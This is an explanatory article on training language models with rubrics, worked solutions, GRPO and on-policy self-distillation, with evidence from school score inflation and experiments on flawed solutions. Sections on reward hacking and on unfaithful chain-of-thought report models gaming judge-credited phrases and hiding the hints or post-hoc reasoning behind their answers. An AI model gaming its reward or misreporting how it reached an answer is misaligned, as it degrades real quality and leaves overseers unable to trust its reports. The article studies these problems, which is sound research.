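# Training language models on rubrics and worked solutions, and the risk of teaching to the grading scheme

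## What a graded answer key contains and how a model is trained on one

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on an enormous body of general text, then on smaller collections chosen to improve particular skills. Many of those collections consist of questions with answers. A graded answer key is a record in such a collection that pairs a question with a reference answer, a worked solution (a written derivation of the answer), a rubric (a list of marking criteria for that question, each usually with a weight), or some mix of these. Part of the appeal is that these records can cover questions with no single right answer for a simple program to check, as is the case for many questions in medicine and research planning. The risk is that a model, like a student, can learn to collect the marks without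 learning the subject.

One public dataset of science questions includes a problem about finding a chromosome's genetic length. In the problem, a geneticist has estimated the number of exchanges (places where paired chromosomes swapped segments) on each of 100 chromatids (single strands of a copied chromosome). Eighteen chromatids had no exchange, 20 had one, 40 had two, 16 had three and 6 had four. The reference answer explains that genetic length is the average number of exchanges per chromatid, which is 0 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.06 = 1.72 Morgans, or 172 centimorgans. The answer comes with a rubric of seven criteria. One, labeled "essential" and given a weight of 5, rewards computing the weighted average correctly and getting 1.72. Another essential criterion rewards stating the conversion from Morgans to centimorgans.

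When the model answers for a grade, it sees only the prompt. The reference answer, 1.72 Morgans, defines the correct result. The worked solution shows how to reach it, and the rubric divides the answer and solution into items that a grader can check one at a time, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

Records vary a good deal in what they put in the answer and what they leave to the rubric. In the same dataset, a question about the number of visible photons that a 100-watt bulb emits per second has only 10¹⁹ as its answer. The reasoning appears in the rubric, which gives credit for using the bulb's 3% efficiency and for calculating a photon's energy from its wavelength. In a public set of computer science problems, some criteria give credit for defining a table of partial results exactly as the model answer does, so a correct program that used another approach would lose those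 marks. Some records are broken. One question in the science set reads, in full, "What is the identity of the excess reactant?", with no reaction given. The answer is silver nitrate, and an essential criterion gives credit only for naming it, so a model can earn that mark only by a lucky guess.

Language models write many of these rubrics. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write criteria for about 40,000 medical and science questions, working from each question and its reference answer. The instructions defined four categories. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which a response is invalid, important criteria cover key reasoning, and optional criteria cover style or extra depth. These three are presence criteria, which reward including something. The fourth category, pitfalls, covers common mistakes. Absence criteria, which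 penalize errors or other unwanted content, mainly belong here. Pitfalls make up only 13% of the criteria in the medical set and 14.5% in the science set. Even these figures overstate the share of absence criteria, because the instructions allow pitfalls of the form "does not mention ...", which penalize an omission and so effectively reward including something.

### Five uses of one record

The most direct use of a worked solution is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce the solution token by token. The connecting phrases in the genetics answer count as much in training as the arithmetic.

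In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The reward can depend on the final answer alone. For example, a program gives 1 if it finds 1.72 and 0 if it does not. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Where no such check exists, or where the reasoning matters, developers can have a second language model, called the training judge, score the answer against the rubric and use that score as the reward.

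Developers can also give the worked solution to the model as a hint. In self-distillation, one copy of the model gets the question and the solution, and developers train a second copy, which gets only the question, to match the first copy's predictions. Or they can give the solution to the judge, which rates the new answer by comparing it with the solution, without a list of criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, the judge gave a mark from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

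Imitation and self-distillation use the text of the explanation in training, and it is an open question whether the model learns the reasoning in that text or only its format and style. The other three uses pass on only a number, and it is unclear whether a higher number means a better answer.

### From ticked criteria to a reward

The usual rubric reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

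r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The division keeps scores comparable between questions with seven criteria and questions with twenty. Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer is the special case of a single criterion with a weight of 1.

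Suppose a medical question has four criteria: an essential one with weight 1.0, an important one with 0.7, an optional one with 0.3 and a pitfall with 0.8. These are close to the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used. They phrase pitfalls positively (the response "avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the error. An answer that meets every criterion except the important one scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 2.8 = 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75.

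That seems fair, but other cases are less so. An answer that lacks only the essential item scores 1.8 / 2.8 = 0.64, although the rubric's designers consider such an answer invalid. No single flaw is fatal under this formula, so enough minor merits will offset a major fault. An answer that consists of "I am not sure" contains no misinformation, so it earns the pitfall's weight and scores 0.8 / 2.8 = 0.29.

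One way to avoid this is to give the judge the whole rubric and have it assign a single rating. The judge can then fail an answer that omits an essential fact, whatever else it gets right. However, nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other, whereas the sum comes with a record of which criteria the answer met.

### How scores change the model

Training requires a procedure that turns scores into changes in the model. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and the judge scores each one. GRPO then computes each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Training makes answers with a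 positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each question. Questions had an average of 7.5 criteria, so scoring every criterion separately takes about 120 yes-or-no decisions per question. That is a good reason to pick a small, cheap judge, and they used GPT-4o-mini.

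For example, a model might write four answers: one that is perfect, one that lacks the important item, one that lacks the essential item, and one that says "I am not sure". Under the rubric above, their scores have a mean of 0.670 and a standard deviation of 0.257.

| Answer | Criteria not met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1.00 | +1.29 |
| B | important | 0.75 | +0.31 |
| C | essential | 0.64 | −0.10 |
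| D | essential, important, optional | 0.29 | −1.50 |

An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. Training makes answer C, which lacks the essential fact, slightly less likely here because its score is a little below the group's average. In a group with three copies of D, C's advantage would be +1.73, and training would make it considerably more likely. That can be reasonable early on, when C is the best the model can do.

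Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, an answer that beats three tied answers in a group of four gets an advantage of +1.73, whatever the size of the gap. If all four answers meet the essential, important and pitfall criteria and only one adds the optional item, that item is reinforced as strongly as an essential fact would have been in its place. The weights matter when some answers in a group meet one criterion and others meet a different one. Once the model reliably meets the heavily weighted criteria, the lightly weighted ones determine which answers are reinforced, and these tend to be about style and extra detail. If all the answers in a group tie, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if the answers differ in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

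Reward hacking can occur here, meaning that the measured reward rises while the quality it was supposed to track stalls or falls. It requires no intention to cheat, and in this kind of training the model never sees the rubric. When some of its answers happen to contain a phrase that the judge credits, those answers score higher within their group and the phrase becomes more common, whether or not it improves the answer. Gunjal and colleagues suggested that separate, readable criteria may be harder to exploit than the opaque score of a learned reward model. This is plausible, but they ran no controlled test of it.

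### What schools found out first

Education researchers have studied the same problem for decades. In Vermont in the 1990s, Brian Stecher and Karen Mitchell described "rubric-driven instruction", in which teachers used the state's scoring rubric to guide what they taught.

Scores on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, rose quickly. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reported a survey in which the state's teachers credited the early gains far more to test preparation and familiarity than to any improvement in knowledge. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared the gains on KIRIS with Kentucky's gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no rewards or penalties. In Education Week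 (2008), Koretz placed Kentucky among the most serious cases of score inflation in the research literature. The state had built KIRIS around its own standards, so the test was not badly aimed. Koretz's explanation is that any test samples a subject, and that pressure to raise scores draws teaching toward the sample and away from the rest. A rubric also covers only a sample of the things that make an answer good.

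In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found a wide gap between gains on the state's own test and gains on NAEP. They measured both in standard deviations because the tests have different scales. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group of pupils. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color. The state published its questions after each round and wrote similar ones for the next, so pupils had plenty of material to practice on. NAEP gives each pupil only a sample of a much larger pool of questions, and teachers gain nothing from a high score on it.

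Klein and colleagues did not establish the cause, though they thought narrow test preparation was a likely one. A gap between two tests also doesn't prove that the second is right, since they may cover different things. CRESST (2003), a research center on testing, warned that this simple comparison is useful only when the two trends differ very widely. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) add that earlier comparisons covered only selected states and years and did not account for the imprecision in either trend. Linn's *Test-Based Accountability* describes another kind of evidence. In the 1980s, average scores climbed for some years after a district adopted a commercial test, then almost always fell sharply in the first year of its replacement, whereas gains from real learning would have carried over to the new test. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, still list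 inflation and coaching among the side effects of holding schools to account by test scores.

As a remedy, Klein and colleagues proposed "audit testing", the periodic use of an outside test to check the gains on the official one. The outside test is useful because nobody trained for it. For a language model, the official test is the training judge's score. The audit can be an outside judge, meaning a stronger model, a panel of models or human experts who grade the answers but never set the reward. It can also be a held-out test, with questions or criteria that developers kept out of training. If the training judge's score climbs while the audit score stays flat, reward hacking is the first thing to suspect. An outside judge that uses the same rubric can catch marks that the training judge gave too easily, but finding what the rubric omits requires grading the answers by a different standard.

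## School mathematics: training on worked solutions, right and wrong

School mathematics is the easiest place to study what a worked solution adds to training. A program can check the final answer without relying on a judge, and researchers can change a solution without changing the question.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Human workers wrote the problems and solutions, with instructions to explain their work as fully as possible. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 per person.

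Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write a solution before its answer, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Part of that gap may come from a calculator, which did the arithmetic in written solutions but could not be used when the model gave only an answer.

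The other dataset, MATH, has 12,500 problems from high school competitions, also with written solutions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of seeing solutions in training from the effect of writing them in the test, which the GSM8K comparison had changed together. Their largest GPT-2 model got 6.3% of the test problems right after training on answers alone. Adding solutions to the training raised this to 6.9%, about 30 more problems out of 5,000, when the model still gave only an answer in the test. When it wrote out a solution first, accuracy fell to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected a snowball effect, in which one mistake spoils the rest of the solution.

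These results are for models from 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated from the trend at the time that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a freely available model with 32 billion parameters, scored 84.8% on a 500-problem version of the test.

Both 2021 papers also report that a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning, which remains a problem with newer models. One MATH problem is to find the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) for positive a and b with a > b and ab = 8. The GPT-2 model misapplied an inequality, wrote several lines that do not follow from one another, and arrived at the correct answer, 8. A program that checks only the final answer gives this solution full marks.

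The GSM8K result supports the claim that training on explanations makes a model's answers more accurate. People often conflate this with two other claims, which the result does not support: that the improvement comes from the mathematics in the explanations rather than their length, layout or style, and that the explanations the trained model writes are sound. Researchers have to test the first of these by damaging the training solutions on purpose, and the second by checking the model's explanations line by line.

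### Random digits and shuffled steps

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. These solutions are much longer than those in GSM8K and contain false starts, checks and changes of approach, followed by a clean final write-up. Li and colleagues then repeated the training with damaged copies of the solutions, and in one case with an equal number of solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics tests and the share of the original 9.6-point gain that remained.

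| Training solutions | Average accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | – |
| Correct | 66.3% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 67% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% | 78% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 55% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | none |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 5% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | none |
| All exploratory steps deleted | 49.5% | none |

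Li and colleagues concluded that structure matters and that the content of individual steps hardly does. The first claim is well supported, since shuffling all the steps wiped out the gain from training. The second is less well supported. Replacing 70% of the digits left accuracy 4.3 points below the baseline with correct solutions, and a loss of nearly half the gain is hard to call minimal. The small differences in the table are also uncertain, because one of the four tests has just 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by 0.8 points.

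A simple calculation may explain why accuracy holds up for so long and then collapses. Suppose each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one. The original digit still appears 37% of the time (30%, plus the 7% of cases where the random digit matches it), and each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. A model that learns these odds and writes the most likely digit will still write the right one. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model learns to write nonsense. If this explanation is right, random errors do little harm until then because they cancel out, and consistent errors should do more.

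Structure and content are also hard to separate. Replacing a solution's numbers with random digits leaves its words, method and choice of operations unchanged. Shuffled steps may each be true, but they no longer form an argument, and most readers would count the argument as part of the content.

The last row is the most relevant to graded answer keys. Deleting the exploratory steps left only the final solution and its explanation, which is roughly what an answer key contains. Training on that made the model worse than it was before. Li and colleagues think a model needs to see dead ends and recoveries, which a clean solution leaves out.

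### How wrong a solution can be

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, used mistakes that a model had made itself. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, of which 22,222 ended in the right answer and 25,778 in a wrong one. Yu and colleagues trained several Qwen and Llama models on one set or the other, and training on the wrong-answer set produced 94.7% of the gain from training on the right-answer set.

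They then tested the models on the training problems themselves, where a model that had memorized wrong answers ought to do badly. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points after training on wrong answers and 23.3 points after training on right ones. In another experiment, they trained larger models on a few hundred problems that those models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The gains came close to those from 3,000 randomly chosen problems. These solutions seem unlikely to have taught the models much new mathematics. Yu and colleagues infer that the models learned a way of working, such as splitting a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through, and applied it to what they already knew.

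However, the solutions with wrong final answers probably still contained a great deal of correct mathematics. The solutions averaged about 1,300 tokens, and one mistake is enough to make the final answer wrong.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a larger model write MATH solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer. Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, scored 23% after training on the right-answer solutions alone. Its score fell to 18% when a quarter of the training set was flawed throughout, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when the whole set was flawed, which is below the 12% it scored before this training. So wrong mathematics in the training solutions does lower the score when there is enough of it.

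Chandra and colleagues also read small samples of ordinary model-written solutions. Among those by the larger Gemma model, four of ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed, while six of ten with wrong answers had only minor problems. One flawed solution counted the ways to choose four courses from a list, counting some combinations twice and missing others, but still got the correct total of 9. The final answer is therefore a crude measure of a solution's quality, and sorting solutions more finely seems to help. *EntroCoT* (2026) describes a filter for finding training solutions with right answers but wrong steps. Filtering improved the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.71%.

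Chandra and colleagues trained models on 594 GSM8K problems and found that model-written solutions ending in wrong answers produced better results than correct human solutions. Gemma-2-2B reached 40% with the wrong solutions and 29% with the human ones, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 59% and 39%. The phrasing of the human solutions was further from what the models would write themselves. When a larger model paraphrased the human solutions to MATH, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details, Gemma-2-2B rose from 17% to 20% and the 9-billion-parameter version from 30% to 37%. The mathematics stayed the same, so the improvement came from the wording. The reported scores are the best that each model reached on the test at any point in its training, which inflates all the figures and makes gaps of two or three points hard to interpret.

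### Right answers with wrong explanations

In much of this work, wrong answers and wrong steps occurred together. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) kept every answer correct and changed only the explanation. The study used question answering instead of mathematics because simple rules could generate and check the explanations there.

In one example, the model gets a list of facts about Morus Hasratyan's employers and has to say where else Hasratyan worked while at Haigazian University. The correct explanation identifies the time relation ("during") and quotes the relevant fact, that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect explanation gets both steps wrong but still gives the museum as the answer. A third training set had answers without explanations.

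| Test | Model | Answers only | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web search questions) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short logic stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
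| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect explanations beat correct ones in three of the seven rows and lost in the other four, so they were not harmless. More surprisingly, bare answers beat correct explanations in five rows, so the explanations did not raise accuracy on those tests. A likely reason is that the answer is often in the passage, where a model can find it in one step. A model has less chance of doing that with a word problem that requires several calculations.

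Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of explanation, with 25 people for each kind. DeepSeek R1's long, rambling reasoning was the best training material for all but one of the models, but readers liked it least. They rated it 3.31 out of 5 for helping them understand the model's conclusion, compared with 4.86 for the short rule-based explanations.

### Reinforcement learning after bad examples

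Developers often fine-tune a model on solutions before using reinforcement learning. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested how far reinforcement learning can repair damage from fine-tuning. They sorted mistakes that a small model, OLMo-2-1B, had made into six types, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. They then used a program to insert these mistakes into GSM8K solutions and carry each one through the rest of the solution. In a problem about a class of students, multiplying instead of dividing changes the answer from 18 to 72.

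They varied the type of mistake, its place (first or last equation), the share of the training set that contained it, and whether the solution, the answer or both were wrong. Including one clean run, there were 361 versions. Counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right, average accuracy after fine-tuning alone fell from 43.61% with clean data to 13.80% when every example was corrupt. This is far worse than what Yu and colleagues saw. GSM8K solutions are only a few lines long, so one mistake ruins a larger part of them. The planted mistakes also follow fixed patterns, which a model can learn in a way it can't learn random noise.

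Misra and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO on the original GSM8K problems, rewarding correct final answers. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, the same as after clean solutions, and the worst version ended only 1.83 points behind. They also tried replacing the solutions with eight one-line sums that had the right layout and the wrong total, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO, that model reached 69.30%, against 60.71% for the one that had started from the full set of clean solutions and 35.00% for GRPO with no prior fine-tuning. Eight correct sums led to only 60.93%. There is no obvious reason why training on false sums should work better than training on true ones, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

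Misra and colleagues interpret this to mean that fine-tuning teaches the form and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. That fits their results, but training still needed correct answers, which the reward used as numbers instead of text. The test program also accepted answers only in one exact layout, so a model that had not learned the layout lost marks however good its arithmetic was. When each model got 32 attempts per problem, GRPO alone reached 80.1% and the others scored less than 10 points higher, which suggests that the model had much of the ability before training. The experiment covers one small model and one dataset.

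Models can also be trained on flawed solutions. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a model had to continue from a solution containing one planted mistake. On test problems with a flawed opening, the model solved 24%, compared with 19% after the same training on clean problems and 20% before training. Its accuracy on ordinary problems did not fall.

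### Valid examples, invalid derivations

Most of these experiments scored only the final answer, which leaves open whether the models' solutions are sound. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) checked every step. They used iGSM, a program that generates problems in the style of GSM8K along with a map of which quantities depend on which. One problem is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given facts about the manatees in the marsh and the organs in a manatee. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. A checker checks whether each step uses the right quantities, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the last step computes the requested quantity.

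Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on only valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, it answered 98.8% of problems correctly, and 0.5% of those correct answers had invalid derivations. On problems longer than those in training, it answered fewer correctly, and a larger share of its correct answers had invalid derivations. At 20 operations, it answered 83.3% correctly, and 7.5% of those answers had invalid derivations. At 23 operations, the figures were 58.0% and 31.6%.

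That last group contains 750 solutions, of which 384 look correct until one compares them with the problem. Most often a step used the wrong quantity, which happened to have the same value as the right one or to give the same result. In 119 cases a wrong number was later multiplied by zero. Such coincidences are much more common with only 23 possible values than in ordinary arithmetic, so the 31.6% will not apply to other kinds of problem. The more important finding is that sound examples, with no incentive to cheat, did not guarantee sound solutions on harder problems.

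The same setting gives a cleaner test of whether the content of the solutions matters. Across the training range, models trained on solutions to unrelated problems still answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while a model trained with no solutions answered 87.6% correctly. Many of these problems were short enough to solve without writing out a solution. At 15 operations, accuracy was 98.8% with valid solutions, 24.7% with no solutions and 19.9% with unrelated solutions, so the content mattered on long problems. It did not have to be readable, though. When the first 30% of sentences in every training solution contained the right tokens in random order, the model still answered 74.9% of questions correctly, but none of its own solutions passed the checker.

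Some apparent signs of good reasoning are also copied. The model trained on solutions without superfluous steps left such steps out 99.9% of the time on problems requiring 15 operations, which looks like planning. A model trained on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem left them out only 40.2% of the time. Rewarding the final answer does not discourage padding or invalid steps, which is one reason to reward sound steps directly.

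### Whether the explanation is how the model got there

Even when a derivation is sound, the model may have reached its answer another way. Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency means that the written reasoning determines the answer, and necessity means that the model uses that reasoning to reach it. An explanation that the model makes up after settling on an answer can look sufficient without being necessary.

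One common test adds a misleading hint to the question. In the typical failure, the model changes its answer to match the hint but writes almost the same reasoning and never mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36%. In their explanations, the models defended whichever option they had picked and never mentioned the order. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes work in which Anthropic traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it already had.

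Some of the evidence is positive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, as well as studies of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on its answer. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, models rely more on their written steps when a problem requires more computation and when they have been trained specifically for reasoning. Larger models without that training tend to bypass their steps.

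If so, a strong model is least likely to get its answer from its written solution when the word problem is easy. Harder problems should make the model depend on what it writes. But the harder problems in iGSM also had the most invalid derivations, and Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model can need its written steps and still get them wrong.

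## Showing the solution to a second copy of the model

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate even the phrasing of a worked solution. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, proposed a way to learn from a solution without imitating it. Their method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, writes an answer without seeing the solution. The other, the teacher, sees the solution and predicts each next token of the student's answer. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text it wrote itself.

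GRPO and OPSD both train a model on its own answers, but GRPO gives each answer a single score, while OPSD provides a target for every token, even in a wrong answer. If OPSD works as intended, these targets teach the student the reasoning in the solution without showing it the solution. Researchers can test this by withholding the solution from the teacher, or replacing it with the solution to another problem, and checking whether the student learns less.

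### One training step

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student sees only the problem. The teacher's prompt also includes a reference solution, which differentiates to get 6x + 2 and substitutes to get 14, followed by an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher then reads the student's answer instead of writing one and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the student has written "6x +", the teacher will probably assign nearly all the probability to "2", while a weak student may spread the probability over several numbers.

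Let q(v) be the teacher's probability for a token v at some position, and p(v) the student's. The gap between them is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over every token in the vocabulary:

D = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

D is zero when the two copies assign the same probabilities, and it is large when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. The loss is D averaged over all positions in the answer and over all problems. Training changes only the student, so the teacher remains a copy of the starting model.

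Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gaps were not about mathematics. They used keyword lists to pick out style words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", and mathematical words, such as "factor" and "equation". For Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap was 0.85 at style words and 0.14 at mathematical ones, so the student would mostly have been learning a manner of writing. They therefore capped, or "clipped", what each token in the vocabulary can add to the sum:

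D_clipped = Σ min( q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)], τ )

τ is a small number, 0.05 by default in the released code. The cap made training more stable, but it has a side effect that matters later.

### The reported gains

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems: the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). "Best" means the highest score on each test at any checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

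| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | GRPO (best) | OPSD (step 100) | OPSD (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The gain at 1.7B is substantial. At the two larger sizes, OPSD beats GRPO only when both are scored at their best checkpoints, and picking these by their test scores inflates the figures. The reduction in computation is clearer, since OPSD needed one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO needed eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. Fine-tuning on the solutions made every model worse. Zhao and colleagues blame the solutions' concise style, which shortened the models' answers in the tests. Li and colleagues saw a similar loss when they deleted the exploratory steps from their training solutions.

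Qwen3 models have an optional "thinking mode", in which they write a long stretch of exploratory reasoning before the answer. With the mode off, they start on the answer directly, though they can still show their steps. Zhao and colleagues trained with thinking off for the student and on for the teacher, because this gave the best results. The teacher therefore had two advantages over the student, the solution and the thinking mode. Zhao and colleagues ran no version without the solution, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

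### Taking the solution away

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) first checked that the teacher can use a solution at all. For each of three Qwen3 models, they collected difficult MATH problems that the model had failed on all 12 attempts, then had the teacher write its own answers.

| What the teacher saw | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
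| Problem only | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Problem and another problem's solution | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Problem and its own solution | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |

The teacher uses the solution, but often by copying it. In a sample of the improved answers, a third closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half were self-contained derivations.

The solution also raised the teacher's success rate by 22.5 to 26 points when it had to continue from a student's answer that already contained an error. But even with the solution in view, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the partial answers that contained an error, and at the 4B and 8B model sizes it flagged fewer than it did without the solution. A teacher can get from a wrong line to the right answer by solving the problem again, without noticing what went wrong. This is a serious weakness if the student has to learn to find its own mistakes.

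Qiu and Agarwal then trained students under a teacher with thinking on, giving the teacher the solution in one version and not in the other. They used three random seeds for each version and tested the students on five competitions, with 12 answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy after 100 steps.

| Test mode | Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | None | 8.7% | 16.1% | 18.3% |
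| | Teacher with solution | 8.5% | 28.7% | 36.1% |
| | Teacher with problem only | 9.9% | 43.9% | 44.7% |
| Thinking on | None | 36.3% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| | Teacher with solution | 41.6% | 60.3% | 64.6% |
| | Teacher with problem only | 39.0% | 61.0% | 64.5% |

With thinking off, the 4B student gained 12.6 points from a teacher with the solution and 27.8 from a teacher without it. The 8B student also gained more from the teacher without the solution, though the size of the gap varied a good deal between seeds. Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage", meaning that the student learns to do with thinking off what the same model could already do with thinking on. The gains are large because accuracy with thinking off starts low. With thinking on, there was little left to gain, and giving the teacher the solution made almost no difference at 4B and 8B.

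Two results favor the solution. At 1.7B with thinking on, the solution teacher's students led at every checkpoint and finished 2.6 points ahead. With thinking off, the solution teacher's students also led at all three sizes after 20 steps, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. However, both groups had fallen below the starting model by then, so the solution had only made the early drop smaller.

### Swapping in the wrong solution

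A solution gives the teacher more knowledge but also lengthens its prompt, and the extra text could change its predictions regardless of its content. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by comparing prompts that were identical except for containing the right solution, another problem's solution or no solution. The table shows average accuracy with thinking off on the three tests that Zhao and colleagues used, taking the best checkpoint for each version and averaging over four seeds.

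| Teacher's mode | Solution shown | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 10.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking on | Right one | 19.5% | 33.1% |
| | None | 12.3% | 44.6% |
| | Another problem's | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Thinking off | Right one | 11.0% | 19.5% |
| | None | 7.5% | 20.4% |
| | Another problem's | 12.7% | 19.1% |

At 8B, turning on the teacher's thinking mode raised the student's accuracy by 14 to 24 points, while the right solution helped no more than a wrong one. At 1.7B, some solution in the prompt helped, but another problem's solution helped slightly more. When tested with thinking on, the 1.7B students scored 41.8% with the right solution, 41.0% with a wrong one and 39.7% with none. These gains over no solution are close to the lead Qiu and Agarwal found at that size, which suggests that most of that lead came from having solution-like text in the prompt.

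The correct solution gave the best average in only 3 of 18 comparisons, each time by less than a point. The comparisons covered four Qwen3 sizes in both teacher modes and both test modes, plus another model family. Plain fine-tuning on the solutions beat every OPSD version in the table, scoring 27.9% at 1.7B and 50.0% at 8B.

With thinking off, the prompt already contains an empty thinking block, so the model should go straight to its answer. But students of thinking teachers picked up the habit of thinking first. They often reasoned at length, wrote the marker that ends a thinking block, and then wrote out a clean solution. In some runs, 69.9% of answers contained this stray marker, which the base model and the GRPO models never produced. Answers also became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long.

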